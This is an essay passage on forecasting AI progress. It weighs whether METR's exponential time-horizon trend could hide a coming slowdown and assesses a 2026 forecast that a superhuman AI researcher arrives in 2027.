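Doubters can accept everything in Todd's table and still reject the next forecast. Every trend that ended had a good record until shortly before it ended. Spending on computing has driven much of the progress, and it can't keep growing exponentially for very long because it would eventually outgrow the economy. Forecasters who assumed the fastest rate also look best after a period when that rate continued, and would have looked worst if it hadn't.

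The data can't rule out an approaching slowdown. METR rejected the idea of fitting its trend with a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data would imply wildly different ceilings. A curve that levels off starts out looking like an exponential one. If the time horizon follows a logistic curve over time, with ceiling *L*, and *E* is the exponential curve that matches its early growth, then

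$$\frac{E}{\text{actual}} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{actual}/L}$$

When the time horizon has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential curve is only 11% too high. At half the ceiling, it is too high by a factor of two, which is about the uncertainty of a single METR estimate. Results from several models in a row would show the slowdown sooner than a single result would, but growth could have slowed considerably before anyone was sure.

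This possibility is a good reason for wide margins of error but a poor reason to expect a slowdown in any particular year, because people could have made the same argument in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A doubter who wants to forecast better than the trend has to say what will run out and roughly when. Forecasters who expect a speedup have to be as specific about its cause and timing.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind *AI 2027*, makes the unusually bold forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The team defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers without AI. It bases the forecast partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of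 AI.

The forecast has a date and a criterion, and its only exception is if companies deliberately slow down. A model that gives bad advice about a car wash in 2027 will hardly count against the forecast, because a system that makes that mistake could still replace a company's researchers. But researchers have to decide which findings matter and which experiments are worth running. If by autumn 2027 AI still can't design a test that METR's staff find useful and doesn't meet Epoch's standard on any research task, the forecast will be very doubtful even before its deadline.
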